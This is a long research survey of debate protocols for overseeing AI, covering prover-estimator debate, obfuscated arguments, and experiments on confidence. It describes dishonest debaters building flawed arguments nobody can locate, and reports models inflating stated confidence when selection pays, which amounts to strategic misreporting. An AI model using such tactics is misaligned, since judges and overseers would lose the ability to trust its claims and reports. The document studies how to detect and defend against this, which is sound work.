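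Repairing inconsistent forecasts helps less than the correlations suggest. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, and found no reliable gain in accuracy or in coherence on the other rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) started from a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to search. Moving its forecasts to a consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts consistent, but the Brier score became 4% worse. A model trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but a judge has to read the arguments to decide which number to change.

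Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence on every rule. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced its guaranteed-profit violations by 15% overall and by 75% on the conjunction rule, but worsened its performance on the negation rule.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

A debater that sees all its own statements can choose probabilities that are consistent with each other. Cross-examination makes this harder by questioning separate copies of the debater. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed it in *Writeup* (2020), which describes experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. They proposed it because dishonest debaters were making vague statements and later claiming whichever meaning was convenient.

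In this protocol, a debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and show the judge one of the answers. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail of its story in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed account to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

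A questioner could ask one copy of the medical debater about safety and another about effectiveness. To defend the debater's 90%, both copies would have to inflate their numbers without seeing each other's answers. A debater that always adds a generous margin could still pass, because its copies would inflate their answers in the same way. Conflicting answers don't prove dishonesty either, since Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. A questioner who can choose among ten answers will also tend to pick the most damaging one, so the judge would learn more from the average of all ten.

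In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, the original game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination greatly extends this range, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. The later protocols account for the limited computing power of real debaters.

### Checking one disputed probability

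*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge checks only one step. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, debater A must decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. A states the probability that a human rater would find one, say 3/4. A random draw with that probability then settles the answer for the rest of the review. Independent copies of both debaters supply the random numbers, so neither side can steer the draw.

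Debater B can stop the review at any step where it thinks A's probability is wrong. The judge, called the verifier in this work, then puts the question from that step to human raters many times. If A's probability was 3/4, A wins when the share of raters who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and loses when the gap reaches a set tolerance. Overstating and understating are equally risky for A, and B gains nothing by objecting to an accurate number.

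The tolerance depends on a constant *K*, which describes how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than *ε*, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *Kε*. The tolerance is 1/(4*d*), where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1, it is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The formula in the proof then requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, which is impractical, but the constants were chosen to make the proof work. More importantly, the number of ratings grows with *K*² and not with the length of the review. This advantage disappears if *K* is large, as it can be when small changes at many steps add up.

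The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related protocols with only one debater.

The main limitation is that A has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge, even though they will judge only one of them. For a very long argument, expanding only the part in dispute would take less work.

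### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In recursive debate, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and the process repeats on that subclaim until the dispute is simple enough to judge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious weakness of this method, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw.

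For example, suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. The opponent has to guess which one, and the dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the opponent has one chance in a million of having picked the range with the factor every time, so the judge will almost certainly check a true statement and side with the dishonest debater.

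The opponent could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long honest argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through the prime-number example, because checking a proof of the fast test is much easier than finding factors. They were more concerned by their physics debates, because they thought it possible to construct flawed arguments that did not stand out from honest ones for all the questions they were studying.

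Their work also shows why the opponent needs to state more than one probability per subclaim. If one of two subclaims is false but the opponent can't tell which, giving each a 50% chance of being true doesn't rule out that both are true. It should give the first a 50% chance, and the second no chance if the first is true.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2026 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater, the prover, answers the question and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

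At the start, the prover answers yes or no and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The protocol makes a random draw with that probability, and the prover receives a small reward if the draw agrees with its answer. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims, whose answers together determine whether the claim is true.
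3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from these probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true.
5. The prover gains or loses points depending on whether the result lies in the direction it named. The estimator receives the opposite score.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim with the probability the estimator has just given it.

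After the last round, human judgement decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The prover's reward in each round is

weight × *s* × (*z* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and *z* is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. The direction *s* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".

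Suppose the estimator has given 0.9 to the claim that the drug is safe and effective, and the prover says that this is too high. The estimator then gives 60% to the drug being effective and safe, 20% to effective but unsafe, 15% to safe but ineffective, and 5% to neither. These numbers imply a probability of 0.6 for the claim. In 60% of draws the claim is true and the prover loses 0.1. In the other 40% it is false and the prover gains 0.9. The expected reward is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, multiplied by the round's weight. If the prover had said "too low", it would have lost 0.3 times the weight on average. The prover names the direction before seeing the new probabilities, so it has to predict the inconsistency.

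### Stability

The protocol works for an honest prover only if small errors about the subclaims cannot completely change the answer to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the claim they support is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. This must hold even if the errors are correlated.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. An estimator could claim that a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies is wrong. Each favourable study would then have only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would always be false. An error of 1/4 in the subclaims produces an error of 1 in the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. By the same reasoning,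 *ρ* would be 2 if all the studies were favourable and 51 if only 51% were.

If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims, *ρ* equals *q*. Mathematical proofs usually have this form, since one false step invalidates them.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by conditional probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others). The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The difference matters because each study may have only a 25% chance of being wrong overall, but a much higher chance once several others have turned out to be wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and corrected the error.

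### Why honesty pays

The weights grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, and the final human judgement has a weight of 1. This prevents the estimator from hiding a large error by spreading it over the subclaims.

Suppose *ρ* is 4 and there is one round before the human judgement. The main claim is true, but the estimator gives it only 60%, an error of 40 points. The estimator gains 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025 from this error through the initial draw, which has a weight of 1/16. If it then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they conflict with the 60%, and it loses 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. It may be able to avoid the conflict by making 10-point errors on the subclaims, since stability allows these to add up to 40 points. But the honest prover then chooses a subclaim with a 10-point error, and the estimator loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 at the human judgement. Either way, it ends up 0.075 worse off than an honest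 estimator.

In the completeness part of the theorem, a prover that knows the answers to all the subclaims and whose argument is *ρ*-stable can get an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the number of rounds before the final judgement.

Soundness, in turn, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. In the prime-number example, the estimator assumes that *x* is not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. It therefore assigns 90% to each subclaim "this range contains no factor". If the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but it loses 0.9 the other time, so its average reward is zero. The estimator doesn't need to know where the factor is to achieve this, as long as its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty.

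In general, for any prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

P(the prover's answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is a margin that can be made smaller with more computation. This doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't escape the limit by choosing an unstable argument. With *ρ* = 4 and two rounds, a prover that always answers correctly and has stable arguments can earn at least 1/64, or about 0.016. One that is right half of the time can earn at most about 0.008 plus *η*. The difference is small, so *η* has to be smaller still.

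### The cost, and arguments the protocol rejects

For questions of length *n*, a single debate takes on the order of *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*³/*η*² calls to the debaters' abilities. Each additional subclaim multiplies the exponential factor by eight, because the estimator has to cover every combination of answers, so the number of subclaims per round must stay small. Halving *η* quadruples the number of calls, and *η* has to shrink as *ρ*^(*d*+1) grows. The protocol saves much work over checking the full argument only if *ρ* is far smaller than *q*, as when many studies point clearly in the same direction.

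The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly finding a way for the prover to distinguish the stated probabilities from the truth, then correcting them. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The result also assumes that the two debaters have similar abilities, because a prover could exploit a flaw that it can locate but the estimator can't.

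Stability remains the most disputed requirement. Beth Barnes raised it in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the earlier version. She argued that the protocol does not solve the original examples, because the difficulty was always to accept honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. A judge can already avoid being deceived by rejecting all such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their protocol rejects correct arguments when the prover can find only unstable ones. They suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For the earlier version, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They left open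 whether weaker assumptions would also be enough, and a judge may find it hard to tell whether evidence is independent.

Guan and Hou (2026) had little success in a first attempt to train models with the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, they used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's Brier score did not improve reliably, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the estimates stayed near 50% and the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, but their models were small, the debates were short and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the right rewards are not sufficient for learning in such a setup. It provides little evidence about whether stronger debaters could learn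 the strategies in the proof.

### What the final judgement adds

Without the last round, prover-estimator debate would test only whether the estimator's probabilities agree with one another. An estimator could give 90% to a false claim and choose matching probabilities for all the subclaims below it, and no earlier round would expose the error. The human judgement in the last round is the only information in the scoring that comes from outside the debaters. If the last claim is false and the estimator has given it 90%, a prover that said "too high" gains 0.9 at full weight, more than it could have lost in the earlier rounds.

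The theorem assumes this judgement is correct. Repeated judgements can average out people's random errors, but not a bias they share. In the discussion of the 2025 summary, Charlie Steiner gave the example of judges who always find positive-sounding claims more probable. Even an estimator that predicted the judges' answers could lose, because those answers may not be coherent. The prover could choose subclaims that force the estimator to contradict either the judges or its own earlier probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a major unsolved problem. He was particularly worried about using such protocols to supervise automated safety research, where people may be too ready to believe that a new method works.

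## Experiments: what debaters report about their own confidence

A debater may report too much confidence because it overrates its own case or because it is rewarded for reporting a higher number. Experiments on language models have found both causes. Some researchers ask debaters to bet on their own victory. Others keep an answer and its evidence fixed and change the reward for reporting high confidence.

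### Ten models bet on winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models debate six policy motions. One debater argued for the motion (the Proposition) and one against it (the Opposition) over three rounds of speeches. After each speech, both debaters stated their chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100, which the paper calls a bet, and wrote their private reasoning.

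Each of the four conditions had 60 debates. In the main condition, two different models debated. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself. In one of these, the copies were given no further information, in another they were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in the third each side's bets were public. The table gives the average bets in the three conditions where bets were private, and the totals for the two sides.

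| Condition | After the first speech | After the last speech | Total for both sides, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 145.8% to 166.6% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 128.2% to 150.4% |
| Copies, with the odds stated as even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 100.0% to 114.2% |

Half of all debaters lose, so the average bet should be 50%. In the main condition it was almost 23 points too high after the opening speeches, and it rose further during the debate. By the expected-evidence rule, a debater should not expect new arguments to raise its confidence on average. A good speech improves one side's chances and reduces the other's by the same amount, so the average over both sides should not change. If debaters start out too confident, their opponents' replies should lower their confidence.

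Debates between copies of the same model rule out one innocent explanation for the debaters' confidence, which is that a model may believe it is better at debating than a different model. It can hardly believe that it is better than a copy of itself. Copies started 8.8 points lower than debaters in the main condition, but they then raised their bets by 11.1 points, slightly more than the 10.4-point increase in the main condition.

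When the copies were told that the odds were even, their average first bet was exactly right, probably because the models repeated the number in the prompt. Their bets still rose by 7.1 points, so the prompt corrected their initial confidence but not how they responded to the debate.

A "red-teaming" prompt, which asked models to consider how they might lose as well as how they might win, had more effect, cutting the rise in confidence to about 3 points. However, a smaller rise doesn't show that debaters are calibrated. A debater that bet 65% after every speech would show no rise and still be 15 points too high on average.

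The ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current models may bet differently. The experiment is easy to repeat because its main result doesn't depend on deciding who won each debate.

### Why the two averages must add up to 100%

If a debater is calibrated, its average bet equals the share of debates it wins. Suppose it bets 80% in 60 debates and 30% in another 40. It should win 48 of the first group and 12 of the second, for a total of 60 wins in 100 debates. Its average bet is also 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%).

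Its opponents win the other 40 debates, so their average bet must be 40% if they are calibrated too. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two sides' stated chances of winning,

average of *a* + average of *b* = P(first side wins) + P(second side wins) = 100%

The calculation requires only that every debate has one winner and that both sides bet on the same verdict. It doesn't matter who decides the verdict or whether the decision is good. The two sides can also differ in ability. If the Opposition has an easier task on every motion, its average bet should be above 50% and the Proposition's below 50% by the same amount.

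The excess is a lower limit on miscalibration, because the average gap between confidence and success cannot be smaller than the gap between their averages. Across all debaters in the main condition, the expected calibration error was therefore at least 0.229 after the first speech and 0.333 after the last, no matter which debaters won.

This test resembles the negation rule, but that rule covers one debater's probabilities and must hold for every claim. Two debaters can have different information, so their probabilities need to sum to 1 only on average.

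The same test works for claims of fact. If one debater argues that a drug is safe and effective and its opponent argues the opposite, exactly one of them is right. Over many such debates, the two debaters' average confidences in their own positions should add up to 100%. Checking this doesn't require knowing the answers, so it is one of the few calibration tests available for the questions debate is meant for.

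The test can only detect errors that don't cancel out, though. A debater that always bets 90% against an opponent that always bets 10% passes, even if each wins half of the debates. So does a pair that bets 50% every time and gives the judge no information. A failure also doesn't show which side is overconfident. The test would help a judge discount confidence in general, but it wouldn't help the judge choose between the two debaters.

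### How much a pair of high bets proves

In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both sides put their own chance of winning at 75% or more. These estimates can't both be accurate given all the information in the debate, but they can both be honest and calibrated if each side has information that the other doesn't.

For example, suppose each debater draws strong or weak material with equal probability and sees only its own. Strong material beats weak, and a coin toss decides the debate if the two are equal. A debater with strong material faces weak material half the time and always wins, and it wins half of the remaining debates, so it should bet 75%. In a quarter of all debates, both sides draw strong material and correctly bet 75%. In another quarter, both draw weak material and correctly bet 25%, so the average bet across all debates is still 50%.

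A single pair of high bets is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but calibrated debaters could produce a high average only by chance. How often both sides bet high is also informative, because calibrated debaters can do so in only a limited share of debates. A calibrated debater that bets 75% or more wins at least three quarters of those debates. Since each debate has only one winner, the two sides can bet this high in at most two thirds of debates on average. Each side loses at most a quarter of the debates in which it bets high, and every debate with two high bets produces one of these losses. Such debates can therefore make up at most 2 × 1/4 × 2/3, or one third, of the total, but the observed share was almost twice that.

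Private information is also a weaker justification late in a debate, because both sides have read the same speeches and the main thing neither can see is the other's private reasoning.

### Trouble with the jury

To identify the most overconfident models, Prasad and Nguyen had to know who won each debate, so they had a jury of AI models decide. The jury was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates (38.3%). The Opposition won 43 of the 60 (71.7%). If the two sides had been equally strong, the Opposition would be expected to win about 30 by chance, plus or minus four.

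The motions may have been easier to attack than to defend. The jury may also have favoured the Opposition for a reason unrelated to the arguments, such as the order of the speeches. The verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations, and a calibration curve based on them would include any jury bias. A debater might look overconfident only because it had argued for the Proposition more often.

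The total of the two bets avoids this problem because each debate has exactly one winner, whatever the verdicts. The same reasoning shows how much overconfidence worsens the Brier score. If two opponents both bet 83.3%, the winner scores 0.03 and the loser 0.69, for an average of 0.36 whichever of them wins. If both bet 50%, they each score 0.25. If the debaters had known about the jury's lean and bet 72% as Opposition and 28% as Proposition, they would have averaged 0.20 without reading any speeches.

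The split verdicts suggest another reason for debaters to bet cautiously. A debater predicting the result has to predict the judge as well as assess the arguments. If jurors often disagree, even a debater with the better case should usually bet fairly close to 50%.

### Overconfident or bluffing?

The high bets could be strategic. A debater might want to look strong to its opponent, or might treat confidence as part of its role. Prasad and Nguyen report that models' private reasoning sometimes did not match their bets, which would fit this explanation.

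Most of the evidence suggests that the overconfidence is sincere, or at least a habit that doesn't depend on an audience. Bets were already far too high in private, and in debates between copies of the same model, the average public bet was nearly the same. If models were bluffing for an audience, their private reasoning should have disagreed with their bets more often once the bets became visible. Where the reasoning stated a number, it conflicted with the bet in 20.4% of cases when bets were public and 17.6% when they were private. With three bets from each of two debaters in 60 debates, chance alone produces differences of about this size. Across all bets, including those where the reasoning gave no number, the reasoning agreed with the bet in 86.2% of cases in public and 86.1% in private.

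The comparison of public and private bets could conceal some bluffing because the public prompt also told the models that their odds were even. When bets were private, adding this information lowered the average opening bet from 64.1% to 50.0%. If it had a similar effect in public, something else must have raised the bets again, possibly bluffing. Alternatively, the information may have had less effect in public because the prompt expressed the odds differently. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes only whether the opponent sees the bets.

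The paper's betting rule is not a proper scoring rule, so a debater trying to maximise its winnings would not necessarily report its actual belief.

The betting study therefore shows that debaters reported too much confidence, and it provides good but incomplete evidence that their beliefs were overconfident too. Measuring strategic overstatement requires an experiment that changes only the reward.

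### What happens when confidence pays

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment on 200 web-search questions. For each question, six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models each proposed material from the web, and a coordinator kept the proposals from the two agents that stated the highest confidence. Each agent stated an initial confidence, then reported its confidence in the same material again under different payment rules.

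In a neutral condition, the second report did not affect payment. In another, the model gained from being selected, and in a third, it also received a Brier-based score. Zhou and colleagues also tested payment rules that deduct the benefit of selection. In those tests, the models could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report, but still chose their own reports. The crossing rate in the table is the share of agents that moved above the cutoff after starting below it.

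| Payment rule | Payoff table available | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Selection only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensation and Brier score | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

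Repeating the question changed the reports by 18.5 points on average even when nothing depended on them, so the reward's effect is measured against this neutral condition. The reward for selection raised the average report by 0.218 relative to the neutral condition (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249), and almost every agent below the cutoff moved above it. Adding the Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still moved above the cutoff.

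These increases are strategic in a sense that the debaters' bets may not be, because the reward changed while the answer and evidence stayed the same. This does not require the models to have calculated anything, since some may have responded to the description of the payments as a hint about the kind of answer the experimenters wanted. Either way, the confidence reported to a judge rises without any new evidence.

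The increase of 21.8 points and the 22.9 points by which the debaters' first bets exceeded 50% measure different things and are close only by coincidence. The increase is measured from a model's own neutral report, which may itself be too high, while the excess in the bets is measured from how often debaters win.

The crossing rate under the Brier score was lower than the theory predicts for a payoff-maximising agent. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so the penalty for any exaggeration smaller than 100 points was less than the benefit. The penalty discouraged exaggeration even though every agent below the cutoff would have gained by crossing it, and nearly half did not cross.

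The models may have shown some of this restraint because they had not worked out the payoffs. When models could consult the payoff table, the crossing rate under the same rule rose to 75.3%, and their reports moved further from their initial confidence. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models with access to the table also received their competitors' reports. But it is a reason not to rely on a weak penalty just because current models show restraint under it.

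### Paying back the benefit, in practice

Both rules that deduct the benefit of selection brought the models' reports within about one percentage point of their initial confidence. The reports produced the same selection as honest ones on 92.5% of the questions under compensation with a Brier score, and on 85.5% under audited pivot scoring. Audited pivot scoring nevertheless had slightly fewer crossings and a slightly better Brier score (0.403 against 0.412). Under the uncompensated Brier rule, the score was 0.729, far worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always reporting 50%.

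The payoff table made honest reporting easy. It computed expected payoffs from the agent's initial confidence, and the honest report had the highest payoff under both rules. The tool did not mark the best option, so the models had to find the highest number and choose it. These results show that models can follow a sound incentive once someone has done the arithmetic, but they do not establish that reading a description of the payment rule would make a debater honest.

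To measure how much overstated confidence hurt selection, Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' choice of report with a program that always chose the one with the highest reward. Six specialist agents examined each of 50 database faults, and the coordinator forwarded two of the six diagnoses. The selection met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases under the uncompensated Brier rule and 90.7% under audited pivot scoring. The diagnoses were the same under both rules, so the whole difference came from the confidence reports.

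The program also showed that the remedy is fragile. Audited pivot scoring and compensation with a Brier score both reproduced the honest selection on 100% of the web questions when the deduction exactly equaled the benefit of selection. When the two amounts differed by 5%, audited pivot scoring did so on only 46.5% of the questions, and compensation with a Brier score on about 15%. In a debate, nobody knows the value of a win to within 5% unless the training procedure assigns that value.

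Better calibration did not remove an agent's incentive to misreport. The DeepSeek agents had the most accurate initial beliefs, with a Brier score of 0.138 compared with more than 0.5 for both Qwen models. Yet under the uncompensated Brier rule, the reports that maximized DeepSeek's payoff were on average 66.8 points from its beliefs, compared with about 20 points for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the distance depends on how far an agent's belief is from the cutoff. Plausibly, the overconfident agents set a high cutoff, and an accurate agent had to exaggerate more to compete with them.

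### Inflation by selection

Best-of-*N* sampling can also inflate confidence, even if no model responds to an incentive. A model produces several answers to the same question, and a scoring rule picks one. If the rule rewards approval as well as calibration, it will tend to pick answers that happen to state higher confidence.

The medical debater's belief is 65%. Suppose it writes four versions of its argument, stating 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%. The judge approves any version that states 70% or more. Approval is worth 0.5, and the Brier penalty has a weight of 1. Stating 70% instead of 65% raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025, so the selection rule chooses the 70% version. The debater had no information about the cutoff when it wrote the four versions.

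Lovén and colleagues tested this kind of selection in an experiment with 540 configurations. The results supported all five hypotheses they had derived from their theory of confidence reports and approval. The effect sizes ranged from 1.10 to 5.35 standard deviations. Even the smallest is large by the usual conventions, but the largest are exaggerated because the estimator uses individual answers rather than whole tasks as the unit. The pattern held in two more families of open-weight models, under a procedure the researchers had fixed in advance.

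They also prove that, if the scoring rule always ranks the more confident answer higher, the gap between stated confidence and the true chance of success grows with the number of samples, approaching the gap at the model's highest stated confidence. Generating more candidates therefore makes the selected answer worse calibrated, even though the model hasn't changed. The same would happen to a debater that drafted many speeches and submitted the one a judge model scored highest, if the judge gave higher scores to confident wording.

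Neither the two experiments on paid reports nor the theory behind them includes an opponent who can challenge a stated confidence. The betting study has real debates but no controlled payment for confidence, so it cannot measure how much of the debaters' overconfidence comes from a desire to win. A direct test would run the same debates with the same evidence and vary only whether a high bet affects the verdict and whether the debater is penalized for being wrong. It would also show whether expecting the opponent to reply makes debaters more careful.

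### Token probabilities as a second signal

All of these measurements rely on numbers that a model reports. A second signal is the probability that the model assigned to each token, or word fragment, as it wrote. The logarithm of this probability is close to zero for a nearly certain token and strongly negative for an unlikely one. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a log-probability of about −0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.3.

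Keramati and colleagues compare these values with the quality of debaters' reasoning. One agent, the Constructor, proposes and supports a position, and another, the Auditor, looks for errors and must provide its own evidence. They report results for one task, essay scoring, in which the Constructor cites the essay to argue for a range of scores and the Auditor challenges that reading. Neither may give a final score, so the token probabilities come from the reasoning. The researchers divide each argument into segments because a model may be more certain in its opening claim than in the middle of its case. A separate language model then grades the arguments and flags critical reasoning failures.

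Token confidence tracked the judge's quality scores about twice as strongly for the Constructor (the proposing agent) as for the Auditor (the critic). It also detected critical failures better for the Constructor, with an AUROC of 0.804 compared with 0.634 for the Auditor. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound argument, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

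Even 0.804 is too low for a judge to reject an argument on this signal alone. A detector of that quality might catch 70% of critical failures while wrongly flagging 25% of sound arguments. If one argument in ten contained a critical failure, the detector would correctly flag 7 arguments in every hundred and wrongly flag about 22, so roughly three quarters of its warnings would be false. The detector would be more useful for choosing which arguments to read closely.

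The weaker result for the critic is a problem for debate, where the judge depends on criticism being sound. The Auditor's task may explain part of this result. Being told to find fault with someone else's text could make a critic's wording predictable whether or not the objection is good. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

A language model also judged what counted as a failure. If the judge model rates fluent, familiar reasoning more highly, and such reasoning also receives high token probabilities, the two measures could agree even if neither indicates whether the reasoning is correct. Keramati and colleagues plan to extend the comparison to mathematics and factual questions, where correct answers are available. Their essay-scoring results compare token probabilities with the judge's assessment of the reasoning, not with the debaters' stated confidence, so they do not show whether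 token probabilities could expose a debater that is 65% confident but reports 90%.

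## Tests of cited evidence: does the source support the claim as strongly as stated?

A judge that doesn't know the right answer can still check whether a source supports the claim a debater cites it for. Experiments on debates have mainly tested whether quotations are genuine. Most of the evidence on judging whether sources support claims comes from studies of scientific papers, literature searches, legal citations and reports written by AI research agents.

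### The check, step by step

Suppose the medical debater says that a trial "proves" its claim, quotes a sentence from the trial report, and states 90% confidence.

| Step | In the medical debate | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split the speech into claims | The drug prevents strokes in people over seventy; it does not cause serious bleeding | The checker drops "over seventy", and the trial then seems to support the claim fully |
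| Record the certainty of each claim | "Proves" for both claims, and 90% for the two together | One number covers several claims, and readers disagree about how much certainty a word expresses |
| Find the cited passage | The results for strokes and for bleeding | The search finds the headline result but misses the breakdown by age |
| Verify the quotation | Software finds "fewer strokes in the treated group" in the report | The words are genuine, but the sentence goes on to say "among patients under seventy" |
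| Judge the support | Only a tenth of participants were over seventy, and the trial lasted a year, so a careful reader gives the whole claim about 65% | The checker relies on what it already believes about the drug |
| Compare support with certainty | The stated 90% is 25 points above the support | Careful readers differ by ten points, so a small gap means little |

The final comparison requires support and certainty to be measured on the same scale. A checker that only decides whether the source "supports" each claim could pass both halves of the medical claim and miss the exaggeration, because the whole claim can be much less probable than either half.

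Errors also accumulate over the steps. If each of the six steps were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be right only 74% of the time.

### Verified quotations

Quotation checking in debate comes from experiments on reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the interface marked the quotations as verbatim. The judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average, and so depended heavily on what the debaters chose to quote.

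Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories with language models as debaters. The debaters marked the passages they quoted. A program checked whether each quotation matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled it verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Sixteen of the 21 human judges answered a questionnaire partway through the project, and 81% said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

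The researchers also tested what the quotations contributed when GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Without quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer can invent a version of the story that the judge cannot disprove. The debaters' arguments evidently helped the wrong side more than the right one. Model judges sometimes believed quotations labeled as unverified, despite their instructions.

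Exact matching suits stories better than medical reports. A program that strips all punctuation would accept "15%" as a quotation of "1.5%". It would also reject an accurate paraphrase, which may be the clearest way to describe a results table.

A quotation can match its source exactly and still not support the debater's claim. The debater may have picked the one favourable passage or left out contrary evidence, such as a second trial that found more bleeding. It may have cut the words from their context, as when "the drug reduced strokes" comes from a sentence beginning "we found no evidence that". Or the passage may be complete and representative but too weak to support the conclusion.

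In a debate, the opponent is supposed to expose these problems by quoting the omitted words or the second trial, but it often fails to. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the honest debater failed to present important evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts. Better debaters should make these mistakes less often, but some correct answers are difficult to demonstrate with quotations, as was the case in 26% of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined. The medical opponent would face this difficulty if the trial had never measured bleeding, because the report might not say so.

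### Scoring how far a claim exceeds its evidence

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures overstatement in scientific papers. It compares claims from a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the paper's main text, figures and tables. A score of 0 means the evidence fully supports the wording, and 1 means the claim is clearly overstated. The dataset has 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences.

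Eight language models produced the labels. They first selected the evidence for each claim, then scored the claim using the paper alone, and scored it again after reading each of the paper's peer reviews. The reviews made the models slightly more critical, raising the average score by 0.028. For the test claims, the researchers averaged all the scores.

Even the retrieval model that found the most relevant passages returned only 48% of them in its top twenty results, though no model could return them all for a claim with more than twenty. That could be enough for a check that needs one supporting passage, but a check that must also find every qualification would often miss some.

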